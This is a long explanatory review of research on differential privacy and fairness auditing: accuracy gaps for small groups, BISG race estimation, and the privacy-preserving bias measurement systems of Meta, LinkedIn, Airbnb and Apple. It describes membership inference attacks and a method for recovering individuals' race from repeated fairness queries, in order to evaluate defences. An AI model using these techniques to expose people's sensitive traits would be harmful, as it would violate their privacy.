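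Private training reduced accuracy even more in health care. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, predicted deaths from the records of 21,877 intensive-care stays. They scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At ε = 3.54, the score of a simple model fell from 0.82 to 0.60. For 14 diseases in 112,120 chest X-rays, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84. Even a very weak privacy guarantee may not preserve accuracy. The X-ray score was still only 0.51 when they used so little noise that ε was about 174,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection.

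The accuracy gaps between Black and white patients, and between men and women, did not widen, because the models predicted poorly for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each group's training records helped or hurt predictions for other patients. Black patients' records helped predictions about Black patients the most when the model was trained without differential privacy, but white patients' records helped those predictions the most under strong privacy. These estimates are weaker evidence than the loss of accuracy, because they varied enormously between patients and covered only one simple model of mortality.

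### Results that point the other way

The 2022 survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* noted that researchers still had a limited understanding of why such gaps arise. Several studies have since found that the gaps can be small or avoidable.

One explanation is poor tuning. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) point out that most earlier researchers had added DP-SGD to a network chosen for ordinary training. They instead searched for the network design and settings, including the clipping norm, that worked best under privacy. In five datasets, they measured the largest difference in true-positive or false-positive rates between any two combinations of race and sex.

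On data about incomes in California, this gap was 44 percentage points without privacy and 85 when DP-SGD was added with no other changes. Using a network chosen for private training reduced the gap to 38 points and raised the overall AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88, almost the same as without privacy. On employment data, the three gaps were 59, 66 and 29 points, in the same order. On Adult, an older income dataset, the redesign left the gap at about 80 points and increased the largest difference in AUROC between groups from 0.13 to 0.18.

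Many of these gaps depend on very few people. The California income test included groups of 10 and 12 members, and a true-positive rate counts only the members with high incomes. On Adult, the tuned private model had a gap of 0.8000 in all ten runs, probably because one group had only five members with high incomes. Searching for a good design also weakened the privacy guarantee. Each training run used ε = 5, but the whole procedure used about 27.

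*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how much differential privacy can change a group's accuracy. A classifier gives each person a score and decides by which side of a boundary the score falls on. Noise in the parameters changes a decision only if it moves the score across that boundary, so confident decisions are less likely to change. The change in a group's accuracy therefore depends on how far the noise moves the parameters and how close the group's members are to the boundary. The limit is proportional to √p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training records.

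At ε = 1, the proof limits the change in the fairness measures due to differential privacy to about 10 percentage points for a model trained on 182,339 celebrity photos, and to less than 0.3 points for one trained on 1.5 million census survey records. The limit depends on the size of the whole training set, so a small group can benefit from the majority's records, but it is looser for a group whose members are close to the model's decision boundary. The proof also assumes that no gradient exceeds a fixed length, so it doesn't cover clipping. The experiments compared only men and women, and they added noise once to the finished parameters instead of using DP-SGD.

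Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) make the boldest claim in their title, *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*. They randomized four sensitive attributes in each training record, left all other data unchanged, and trained models in the ordinary way. On the Adult dataset, women received positive predictions at 44% of men's rate without privacy protection and at about 48% with ε = 0.25, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

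The strength of the randomization explains much of this. If the four attributes share ε = 0.25 equally, randomized response records a person's true sex with a probability of about 52%, barely above chance. The model therefore can't make much use of sex directly, and its remaining bias has to come through other data, such as occupation. The title overstates the results. On public health insurance data, the difference in accuracy between people with and without disabilities grew from 17 to 30 points, although it favored the group that Arcolezi and colleagues class as unprivileged.

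### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers randomized. Small groups lost the most accuracy when gradients were large and the clipping norm was small. Neither Mangold and colleagues nor Arcolezi and colleagues clipped gradients, so their results can't show that DP-SGD is harmless.

The meaning of "small group" also differed. In the digit and species tests, the small group was a rare answer, such as the digit 8. A model can learn little about 8s from pictures of 2s, but it can learn much about the incomes of Native Hawaiians from other people's incomes if education and hours worked are related to income in the same way for both groups. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues criticize Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov for treating rare answers as minorities and for creating some minorities by removing data. The criticism is fair, but many groups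 in an audit do differ from the majority in ways that matter to the model, such as speakers of a dialect in a test of language.

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, showed that the effect of privacy on accuracy gaps between groups depends heavily on the goal of training. They trained models to detect blond hair in about 163,000 celebrity photos, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. With ordinary training, adding privacy at ε = 0.99 widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 56 to 77 percentage points. When they instead trained models to minimize the worst-served group's error, adding privacy narrowed the gap from 51 to 6 points, but overall accuracy was 87%, compared with 93% for the private model with ordinary training.

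This training method reduced the gap on four of the five datasets. However, on one of those four, US product reviews, the overall score at ε = 1.01 was only 0.34, compared with 0.90 without differential privacy. The method also requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to, and many developers don't have that information.

### Smaller gaps in useless models

An accuracy gap between groups can also narrow because accuracy falls sharply in both. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, compared ordinary random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with differentially private ones. They split the people in each dataset by protected attribute and correct answer. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, accuracy among people whose correct answer was the favorable one was lower with the private forests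 by 55 percentage points for those under 25 and by 43 points for older people, falling below 5% in both groups. Accuracy among people with the unfavorable answer rose slightly.

The private model gave nearly everyone the unfavorable answer. That answer was correct for about 87% of people in a version of the same data used in an earlier study, so a model that always gave it would be about 87% accurate. It would also have no gap between age groups in the rate of correct favorable answers, because both rates would be zero. Suleymanov and colleagues found that most fairness scores improved under privacy, and they warn that the improvement often reflects a general loss of accuracy. They report the same pattern for neural networks trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8.

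The model lost accuracy on these people, whatever their age, because their correct answer was rare. An auditor who compared only the two age groups would have missed the failure.

### When a fairer model exposes small groups

Correcting a model's failures can in turn weaken privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. If the data cover only patients with a certain disease, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis. The attacker usually guesses "member" when the model's error on the record is below some threshold, because models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. Random guessing is right half the time.

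Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, strengthened a membership inference attack by using a separate threshold for each subgroup. They then compared ordinary models with models that had to have equal error rates across groups. In an artificial dataset of 2,500 records, the worst-served subgroup had about 50, half of them in the training data. Requiring equal error rates raised accuracy on this subgroup's training records from 48% to 81%, but accuracy on its records outside the training data rose only from 42% to 54%. The model had largely memorized the few examples it had, and the attack's success rate on them rose from 61% to 68%.

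The effect was larger in a dataset of 16,672 law students. Among white students with the rarer, unfavorable outcome, who made up 2.7% of the data, the attack's success rate rose from 71% to 82%, while the model's accuracy on new students in this group rose by only one point, to 12%. For non-white students with the same outcome, the attack's success rate rose only from 73% to 75%, so the increase in exposure was not mainly among the racial minority. These figures assume a very strong attacker, because Chang and Shokri used knowledge of the training data to pick the best threshold.

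Making a model fairer does not always increase privacy exposure. When Chang and Shokri adjusted a finished model's answers instead of retraining it, the attack on the worst-served subgroup became less successful. But the adjustment had equalized error rates mainly by lowering another subgroup's accuracy from 86% to 48%. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods and found that they did not uniformly increase exposure. In their tests, the training method Chang and Shokri had used reduced exposure in random forests but did poorly with single decision trees and neural networks.

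Suleymanov and colleagues found that the smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed. Each member of a small group supplies a larger share of the training data about that group, so removing one record changes the model's outputs more.

Private training limits how well the attack can work on anyone. If the attacker starts with even odds, ε = 1 caps the success rate at about 73%. At ε = 8 the cap is 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection, so an auditor has to measure the actual exposure. In tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, private training usually brought the attack close to guessing. One exception was the smallest subgroup in COMPAS, a dataset on repeat offending, where the attack still beat guessing at ε = 5 under all five fairness methods, even though the models' accuracy on that subgroup had fallen by up to 49 points.

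The choice of attack also affects the result. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, trained hundreds of models on handwritten digits so that they could set a separate threshold for each record. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for certainty, and compared the most and least exposed digits. With per-record thresholds, private training reduced the difference from 4.9 to 3.5 points. An attack with a single threshold understated the difference and did not detect the reduction, giving about 2.5 points with or without private training.

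Yang and colleagues also found that groups with longer gradients were more exposed, and proposed a different clipping norm for each group. If this means clipping the most exposed groups harder, it may further reduce accuracy for the groups that clipping already harms.

### What to test in a privately trained model

An auditor should measure each group's error rates separately for each correct answer, and report the rates as well as the gaps between groups. This would reveal a model that rejects nearly everyone. The auditor should also run membership attacks with a separate threshold for each subgroup, especially if the developer has retrained the model to make it fairer.

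To tell whether differential privacy caused a failure, the auditor needs a comparison model trained on the same data without it. The developer should tune each model for its own kind of training, or the auditor may mistake the effect of a poor choice of network for an effect of privacy. The developer can keep the comparison model in-house so that it doesn't expose people's data to outsiders. Each model needs more than one run because results can vary widely. When Santana de Oliveira and colleagues added DP-SGD to an untuned network for the California income data, the gap between groups had a standard deviation of 17 points across ten runs. The developer can also report how long each group's gradients were before clipping, which shows which groups' gradients clipping shortened most.

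All these tests need exact data on the people in the test set. Suppose 50 of 3,000 test users belong to a small group, and the model is right for 77% of them and 98% of everyone else. If randomized response at ε = 1 protects the group labels, about 830 people will be labeled as members of the small group, but only 37 of them will belong to it. The model will appear to be 97.1% accurate for the labeled group and 97.9% accurate for the rest, so a 21-point gap will look like less than one point.

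Even after correcting for the false labels, the auditor would estimate about 12 errors in the group, with a standard error of about 8. This estimate is too uncertain to rule out the one error expected in a group with no special problem. Private synthetic test data could also hide the failure by leaving out the unusual cases that the model failed to learn.

Arcolezi and colleagues randomized only their training data and tested on the original records. An auditor can also test on original records without weakening the differential privacy guarantee, which covers only the people in the training data. The people in the test set need separate protection, such as limits on who may see their records and which results the auditor may publish.

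## How four companies measure bias without identifying individuals

Most companies don't record their users' race, partly for legal reasons, so an auditor who wants to compare error rates by race usually has to estimate each user's race. LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). LinkedIn, Meta, Airbnb and Apple have each built a system that compares groups without giving analysts a list of each group's members.

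### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Meta and LinkedIn use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two kinds of census table. One gives the racial makeup of people with each common surname, and the other gives the number of people of each race in each place. The formula is

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

where ∝ means that the results for all races have to be scaled to add up to 1.

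Suppose a Native American woman lives in a town with 4,000 white, 900 Black and 100 Native American residents. To keep the numbers simple, assume the country has only these three groups, with 200 million, 40 million and 2 million people respectively. Of the people with her surname, 59% are white, 40% are Black and 1% are Native American.

| Race | Share of people with the surname | Members of the group living in the town, per million | Product | Estimated probability |
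|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.59 | 20 | 11.8 | 55.4% |
| Black | 0.40 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 42.3% |
| Native American | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.3% |

BISG gives her a 2.3% probability of being Native American, even though her town has more than twice the national share of Native residents. The probability is low because her surname is far more common in other groups and her own group is small almost everywhere. Multiracial people are similarly hard to identify because they often share a surname with one parent's group and are seldom concentrated in particular neighborhoods. A distinctively Hispanic surname can be almost enough by itself to identify someone as Hispanic.

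Tests on real records also show lower accuracy for smaller groups. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation* used names and addresses to fill in missing race for people who bought health insurance on HealthCare.gov. The method's AUROC was above 0.90 for each of the four larger groups, but 0.67 for multiracial people and 0.62 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) added first names to the method and tested it on patients. The AUROC was 0.94 for Hispanic patients and 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

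Auditors who use BISG usually don't assign anyone to a single race. They count each person fractionally, so the woman in the example adds 0.023 of a person to the Native American average and 0.554 to the white one. This avoids labeling individuals, but it mixes other people's results into the average for a small group. Suppose a system makes errors for 30% of a group and 5% of everyone else. If the probabilities are right on average and errors depend only on race, the group's estimated error rate is

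5% + 25% × (average probability that BISG gives to actual members)

If a group's members get an average probability of 90%, the estimate is 27.5%, which is close to the truth. If the average is 10%, the estimate is 7.5%. With enough users, this difference would still be statistically significant, but the auditor would mistake a severe failure for a minor one.

The method itself can also produce small differences. It assumes that surname and location are independent among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) says this assumption is often implausible, since relatives with the same surname may live near each other. BISG's errors can also be related to the outcome being measured. If a system works badly in certain zip codes for reasons unrelated to race, an audit using BISG may attribute the failures to whichever groups live there. *Estimating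 Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) reports that such errors are common and generally make estimated disparities too small.

### Empty blocks and noisy counts

BISG multiplies probabilities, so a single zero in a census table can cancel all other evidence. If the census recorded no Hispanic residents on a block, BISG gives someone there named Gutiérrez a zero probability of being Hispanic. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, used voter files from six Southern states to measure how often this happens. The files covered 37.8 million voters, most of whom had reported their race.

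Nearly a million voters lived on a block where the 2010 census showed nobody of their race. Some had moved there since the census, and others may have been missing from the count. They included about 1% of white voters, 20% of Asian voters and 30% of voters in the "Other" category, which covers everyone outside the four largest groups. When BISG assigned each voter to the most probable race, it missed 33% of Asian voters on blocks where the census showed Asian residents, and 47% of Asian voters overall.

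Imai and colleagues' remedy treats the census counts as uncertain. Its simplest form adds one person to every count. Suppose 95% of people with a certain surname are Hispanic and 5% are white, a block's census counts show 50 white residents and no Hispanic ones, and the country has 50 million Hispanic and 200 million white people. Adding one person to each count raises the probability that someone on the block with this surname is Hispanic from zero to about 60%. The full method also uses the estimated race of other people in the file who live on the same block.

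They also added first and middle names, as well as surnames missing from the census list, which includes only surnames held by at least 100 people. Together these changes reduced the overall error rate from 16.7% to 12.0%, and the share of Asian voters missed from 50% to 30%. But better tables help little when a group has few distinctive names, and the method still missed 92% of "Other" voters, compared with 95% before.

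The noise in the 2020 census reduces accuracy much less, at least across a whole state. Kenny and colleagues tested BISG on about 5.8 million North Carolina voters. It misclassified 15.1% of them with either the published 2010 counts or a noisy version at ε = 12.2, and 15.6% with a noisier version at ε = 4.5. For "Other" voters, the AUROC was 0.70 with either the published counts or the weaker noise, and 0.68 with the stronger noise.

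The noise mattered more in a single school district, East Ramapo in New York State, which had to replace district-wide elections with separate wards after a voting-rights case. Kenny and colleagues used BISG to estimate the race of the district's 58,253 voters, then simulated ward maps. Many blocks looked whiter when BISG used the noisy counts at ε = 12.2 instead of the published ones. With the published counts, 6,774 of the simulated maps had two wards where most voters were Black or Hispanic. In 56% of these maps, only one such ward remained when the noisy counts were used.

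### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta built its Variance Reduction System under a settlement with the US Justice Department. It compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it, given the audience that the advertiser chose. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it handles race:

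1. When a user sees an ad, the system adds the user's surname and zip code to a batch for that ad.
2. Once the batch reaches a preset size, a separate tool applies BISG, adds up the results by race and adds random noise to the totals.
3. The system adds these noisy totals to the ad's running counts and clears the batch.
4. If a group's share of the views is below its share of the eligible audience, the system can raise the ad's bid when a suitable user is about to see an ad. It makes this decision without access to the user's race.

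Meta adds noise to protect the counts in every batch, so the total noise grows with the number of batches. Suppose 10,000 people see an ad, in 100 batches of 100. At ε just below 1, with δ at one in 100,000, Meta's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 views per batch. Over all 100 batches, the standard deviation grows to about 48 views. A group that makes up 1% of the audience should account for 100 views, so the noise is about half the group's expected count. If Meta had added noise only once, to the final count, the noise would have been about 5% of the expected count.

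Meta sets the noise to hide one view of an ad, so someone who sees the same ad ten times gets weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

Meta's fairness measure also gives little weight to small groups. It is the percentage of views that would have to move between groups for the actual audience to match the eligible one. If 1% of the eligible audience is Native American and no Native American ever sees the ad, the measure can be as low as one percentage point. An ad that reached men and women in a ratio of 52 to 48 instead of 50 to 50 would score worse, at two points. The first ad might not register even one point, because BISG would assign small probabilities of being Native American to the people who did see it.

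Timmaraju and colleagues report that Meta applied the system to housing ads for all US users and that its fairness measure improved significantly. This is evidence that a company can change who sees its ads without storing a race for each user. But an improvement in the overall measure can come entirely from the larger groups.

### LinkedIn's two teams

LinkedIn divides the data between two teams. A testing team has estimates of members' race, and a product team has records of how its AI system treated them. Neither shows its data to the other. Instead they use secure two-party computation, a set of methods for calculating a joint result from data that stay secret. Osoba and colleagues describe the procedure, which in simplified form works as follows:

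1. The testing team randomizes the self-reported races at ε = 4.5. With six categories, each report stays the same with a probability of 94.7% and otherwise changes to one of the other five. The team then combines these reports with BISG estimates.
2. It lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount. Otherwise an insider could recognize the self-reports because they would be certain.
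3. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, and then encrypts the other team's encrypted IDs. The order of the two keys doesn't affect the result, so the testing team can match the two tables without learning whose records they are. It then deletes the IDs.
4. The product team encrypts its results with a method that lets others add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the race probabilities and adds up the products.
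5. The product team decrypts only the sums for each group and divides them to get the averages.

Before the last step, the testing team multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same random number. The random number cancels out in the division, so the product team learns the average but not the sums used to calculate it. Both teams delete the member-level data afterwards. LinkedIn also lets members opt out, according to its earlier paper, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

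The encryption barely reduces accuracy. Osoba and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 40,000 artificial ranked lists with known differences between groups, and every result was within 0.0003 of the correct value. However, testing the software took at least ten times as much effort as testing a comparable system run by one team.

Randomizing the self-reports affects small groups more than large ones, even though it changes few reports. Suppose 60,000 members have reported their race and 300 of them belong to the smallest category. About 284 of the 300 keep their true label, but about 628 people from other categories are also given that label, so fewer than a third of the people with the label belong to the group. If the system's error rate is 15% for the group and 5% for everyone else, the measured rate among people with the label will be about 8%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.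 An auditor would notice the problem but, unless they corrected for the false labels, would underestimate it.

Osoba and colleagues published results for two AI systems. The first ranks members, and LinkedIn tested whether it placed people from some groups lower than the outcomes justified. The test compares neighbors in the ranking, so it needs many cases where members of the two groups being compared are adjacent. Six categories form 15 pairs of groups, and some pairs would rarely occur. LinkedIn therefore merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. It found no significant disadvantage in the top six ranks.

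This result provides almost no information about Native Americans. If they made up 3% of the merged group, a disadvantage that affected only them would appear in the group's average at about a thirtieth of its actual size. BISG would reduce the measured disadvantage further.

The second system recommends items to members. LinkedIn kept all six categories and compared how well the recommendations were ranked for each. The confidence intervals overlapped for all groups, which LinkedIn counts as low bias. But a small group's interval is wide, so it can overlap with the others even when the group's members get much worse results. The intervals also reflect only chance variation in the sample, not errors in BISG.

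Ranking quality for every group was below 80% of the figure for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the race test left out members outside the US and in certain states. LinkedIn excludes some states because of local privacy laws, so the results don't cover people who live there. The test also can't find failures that affect people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, because its six categories follow a 1997 federal standard that doesn't list them separately. A 2024 revision added a category for them, but LinkedIn had not adopted it for these tests.

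Osoba and colleagues argue that LinkedIn's use of noise gives a stronger guarantee than Meta's because it protects each self-report before any calculation. They put ε = 4.5 at the high end of what researchers consider a strong guarantee on its own, although it lets one person's answer change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 90. LinkedIn adds no noise to the final averages, so someone who saw a group's average with and without one person could work out that person's contribution. LinkedIn tries to prevent this by requiring legal approval and a minimum population for each test. Osoba and colleagues don't give the minimum, so outsiders can't tell how small a group the system is allowed to report on.

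### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse tests whether guests of different races succeed equally often when they try to book a stay. *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) presents the method. Airbnb's booking records identify guests but do not include their race. An outside organization estimates race, and Airbnb anonymizes the records so that analysts cannot connect a race to a particular guest.

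The main protection is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record is identical to at least k − 1 others in all the details someone could use to identify a person. With k = 5, anyone who looked for a particular guest would find at least five matching records. Data holders achieve this by replacing exact values with ranges or removing unusual records.

All five matching guests might still be of the same race, in which case an observer would learn a guest's race without knowing which record was theirs. Airbnb therefore also uses p-sensitivity, which requires the matching records to include at least p different values of the sensitive trait.

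The number k limits how unusual a record can be, but it sets no minimum size for the racial groups Airbnb can study. Fifty guests from a small group could all stay in the data if each had a common booking history. But guests whom hosts treat badly may have uncommon histories. Suppose k is 5, booking results are among the details that could identify a guest, and only three guests had eight of their ten requests refused. Airbnb would have to remove these records or merge them with those of guests who had fewer refusals. If the three belonged to the same small group, Airbnb might lose most of the evidence about that group.

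*Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025) reports that k-anonymity reduces data quality more than the project's other protections do. Earlier simulations had shown that Airbnb could still measure differences in booking success after anonymizing the data. The project has since replaced these custom simulations with general measures of how much detail the data lose. Airbnb can calculate these measures only on records that don't include race, because it never holds identifiable records that do. It therefore cannot check directly whether anonymization removes more detail for one racial group than for another. The average could look good even if a small group lost most of its useful records.

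### Apple's IDs in Wallet

Apple lets people in some US states add an official ID to the Wallet app on their iPhones. To check whether this works equally well for different groups, Apple uses a method called differentially private federated statistics. Villeneuve, Park and McCullough explain the method in *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Apple.

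In federated statistics, an analyst sends a question to many phones. Each phone calculates its answer from data that stay on the device, and the analyst sees only the combined result. Differential privacy adds noise to the answers, either on each phone or after a server combines them. Apple asks users to opt in, tells them what data they will share and keeps the data for 90 days.

The smallest failure Apple could detect depends heavily on where the noise is added. In the earlier example of a 15% error rate against a 5% baseline at ε = 1, an auditor needs about 80 group members if the server adds the noise, but about 780 if each phone does, even when group membership is already known. Participation is also voluntary, so if a fifth of users opt in, the group must be five times as large.

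Members of small groups may also be less willing to take part. Partnership on AI discussed Apple's method with 38 experts, who considered whether people from highly marginalized groups would feel safe disclosing their identities, even to help uncover bias. The experts concluded that protecting the data is not enough to address the risks of collecting it. A company can still choose categories that misrepresent people, or use the data in ways those people did not expect. Partnership on AI did not set out to judge how well the method worked for Apple, so its paper is not evidence that IDs in Wallet treats all groups equally.

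### Randomizing both group and error

Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, propose a different method from Apple's for studying a system that runs on users' own devices. Their method is for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The company often doesn't know which group a user belongs to, and the user's error rate could reveal it. The method therefore uses local differential privacy, which adds noise to protect both the user's group and error rate, and relies on the very large number of devices to average out the noise.

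A simple version shows how large that number has to be. Each device reports one of four answers: member with an error, member without one, non-member with an error, or non-member without one. At ε = 1, the device has a 48% chance of giving the true answer and about a 17% chance of giving each false one. The audit has to distinguish a 15% error rate in the group from a known baseline of 5%.

| Group's share of users | Devices needed | Group members among them |
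|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 116,000 | about 11,600 |
| 1% | about 11.6 million | about 116,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1.2 billion | about 1.2 million |

If the group's share of users shrinks to a tenth of its size, the audit needs a hundred times as many devices, and ten times as many group members, because nearly all the noise comes from people outside the group. Large companies have hundreds of millions of users, so Juarez and Korolova's approach is realistic for a group that makes up 1% of users. For a group that makes up 0.1%, even a billion devices would be slightly too few at this setting.

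### How far these systems resolve the conflict

Osoba and colleagues present LinkedIn's system as proof that a company can measure fairness on an industrial scale while strongly protecting privacy. The evidence supports this claim for large groups with distinctive surnames or neighborhoods. LinkedIn's teams can calculate a group's average without seeing each other's data, and the encryption hardly changes the result.

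Encryption controls who can see the data, but it doesn't make estimates of race more accurate. For Native American and multiracial people, the BISG estimates are the weakest part of the process. LinkedIn estimated that between 21% and 23% of members in every racial group held senior jobs. The estimated gap between white and Black members was 1.4 percentage points, close to the 1.2 points in a separate analysis of self-reports. That comparison did not include Native Americans, so the estimate for them may be accurate or may mostly reflect the jobs of people of other races.

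Self-reported race would be more useful for such groups, even if only a small share of users reported it. If 6% of a group of 5,000 report their race, the auditor has a sample of 300. Without noise, 67 people are enough to detect a 15% error rate against a 5% baseline. LinkedIn decided against relying on self-reports alone because the people who answer differ from those who don't. When it tried to correct for this, it got the direction of the bias right but not its size. That is a good reason not to publish exact figures from self-reports, but the direction may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a group needs a closer look.

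LinkedIn was using its system in production in June 2026, and Airbnb was still developing the measurements for Project Lighthouse in October 2025. The accounts of Meta's and Apple's systems describe earlier stages and do not show whether either company still uses its system.

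## Outside auditors who receive only protected answers

An outside auditor usually cannot open a company's files. The company may instead answer questions about them, such as how much approval rates differ between two groups. Such an answer covers everyone in the test data without naming anyone, but two exact answers can together reveal one person's race.

### Two exact answers and one applicant

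Suppose a lender tests its software on 100 past applicants, 90 of them white and 10 Black. The auditor knows who applied and what the software decided, but not anyone's race. The software approves 45 white and 4 Black applicants, so the lender reports a gap of 10 points (50% minus 40%). The lender then tests a new version that makes the same decisions, except that it also approves Dana, whom the old version rejected. If Dana is white, the white approval rate rises to 46 out of 90 and the gap grows to 11.1 points. If Dana is Black, the Black approval rate rises to 50% and the gap disappears. The auditor can therefore work out Dana's race from the second reported gap.

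Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, studied this problem inside companies, where developers who may not see race ask a compliance team for fairness figures. Someone who controls the model can learn a person's race with one question. If the model approves only Dana, the gap is +1.1 points if she is white and −10 points if she is Black, and the answer also reveals the sizes of both groups. An outside auditor rarely controls the model, but one who can choose which records to include could ask for the gap with and without Dana. Reporting only the size of the gap, not its direction, protects people very little, because the answers still sort them into two groups and anyone can usually guess which race is the smaller group.

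Each answer is an equation in which every approved white applicant contributes +1/90 and every approved Black applicant −1/10. With about as many different questions as people, the auditor can solve for everyone's race. A small minority makes this much easier. The auditor can subtract what the answer would have been if everyone were white, which removes the 90 white applicants from the equation and leaves only ten people to find. A technique called compressed sensing exploits this. The number of questions it needs grows in proportion to

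N₀ · log(n/N₀)

where n is the number of people and N₀ the size of the smaller group. Among 1,000 people, a minority of 10 takes about a fifth as many questions as a minority of 100.

Hamman and colleagues tried this on 100 records from the Adult income dataset, about a tenth of them from Black people. They made versions of one model by adding small random changes to its scores, and the versions were still about 86% accurate on average. The gaps for 40 versions were enough to identify the race of all 100 people. A developer might test 40 versions of a model for ordinary reasons.

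### Noise that depends on the smallest group

The usual defense is to add noise to each answer. The standard Laplace method must add enough noise for the worst possible dataset, in which the smaller group has only two members and one person's race can change the gap by about 50 points. In most datasets, one person changes the gap far less. But if the company set the noise by the actual group sizes, the amount of noise could reveal something about those sizes.

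Hamman and colleagues propose a compromise called Attribute-Conceal. For a single question, it multiplies a random number by 6Δ/ε, where Δ is the larger of

1/N₀ + 1/(N₁ + 1) and e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/6) · (1/2 + 1/(n − 1))

and N₁ is the size of the larger group. The first expression is the most that changing one person's race could move the gap in the actual data. The second is the worst case, discounted by how many people's race would have to change to produce it. The random number comes from a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often.

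By this formula, with 10,000 people and ε = 1, half of Attribute-Conceal's answers would be wrong by more than 3 points if the smaller group had 200 members, and by more than 30 points if it had 20. Half of the Laplace method's answers would be wrong by more than 35 points in both cases. Attribute-Conceal therefore improves accuracy greatly for the group of 200 but barely for the group of 20. Further questions must share the privacy budget, so 40 questions would need at least 40 times as much noise on each answer.

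The published tests look better than this. With 40 questions about 100 people at ε = 10, the average error was 1.2 points, compared with 24 for the Laplace method. These figures are hard to reconcile with the formula, which would put half the answers off by more than 800 points. In simulations with 1,000 people, the error at ε = 10 was above 80 points, which makes the answers useless. At ε = 100, it was 8.3 points when the smaller group had 10 members and 3.1 points when it had 100. Protection was also weaker when the group had 10 members. An attacker identified people's group with 71% accuracy, compared with 56% when there were 100 members and 50% by guessing.

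Another option is to have a trusted third party hold the data on race and answer the auditor's questions. Van der Steen, Vink and Kaya (2023) tested this in *Privacy Constrained Fairness Estimation for Decision Trees*, using models that sort people by a series of simple rules. The auditor asks for a noisy count of each group under every rule that leads to approval. Each person falls under only one rule, so these counts don't have to share a privacy budget. On the Adult data, with about 45,000 people, the estimates were nearly always better than a random guess. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, the random guess was better throughout. It was also better on about 6,000 criminal records, divided into four groups by race and sex, when a rule could apply to as few as 0.1% of people.

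### Letting the auditor choose the people

Imana and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the auditor recruit volunteers. Their design is for social media platforms, whose algorithms score how relevant each post or ad is to each user. To test whether a platform shows job ads fairly, the auditor records each volunteer's race or sex and whether they are qualified for the job. The auditor then uploads a trial ad and, for each group, a list of volunteers. The platform scores the ad for every volunteer and returns a noisy histogram of the scores for each list.

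The platform never has to collect anyone's race, and the auditor never sees an individual's score or the platform's code. The scores need protection because they can reveal personal information. If an algorithm gives an ad for disability insurance a high relevance score for someone, that person may be disabled.

The fairness measure is equality of opportunity, which requires that qualified people in every group be equally likely to receive each score. The auditor finds the largest difference in that likelihood between any two groups at any score and compares it with a limit. For a limit of 20 percentage points, two groups and 100 possible scores, Imana and colleagues calculate that an audit with 95% confidence needs 450 qualified people per group without privacy protection and 1,879 with it. They estimate that the increase is about fourfold for typical settings and prove that it never exceeds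 a factor of 6.34.

Most of this factor comes from the method of proof, which divides the permitted error equally between chance and noise. Halving the error allowed for chance quadruples the required sample. The result is the same for every ε above half the limit (0.1 in this example). At ε = 1, the noise accounts for much less than half of the permitted error, and a better division would reduce the requirement to about 650 people, or 1.4 times the number needed without noise.

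The next table keeps the same settings and shows how precisely the auditor could measure the difference between two groups of each size.

| Qualified volunteers per group | Margin without noise | Margin in the published proof | Margin at ε = 1 with a better division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 points | 61 points | 40 points |
| 20,000 | 3.0 points | 6.1 points | 3.1 points |

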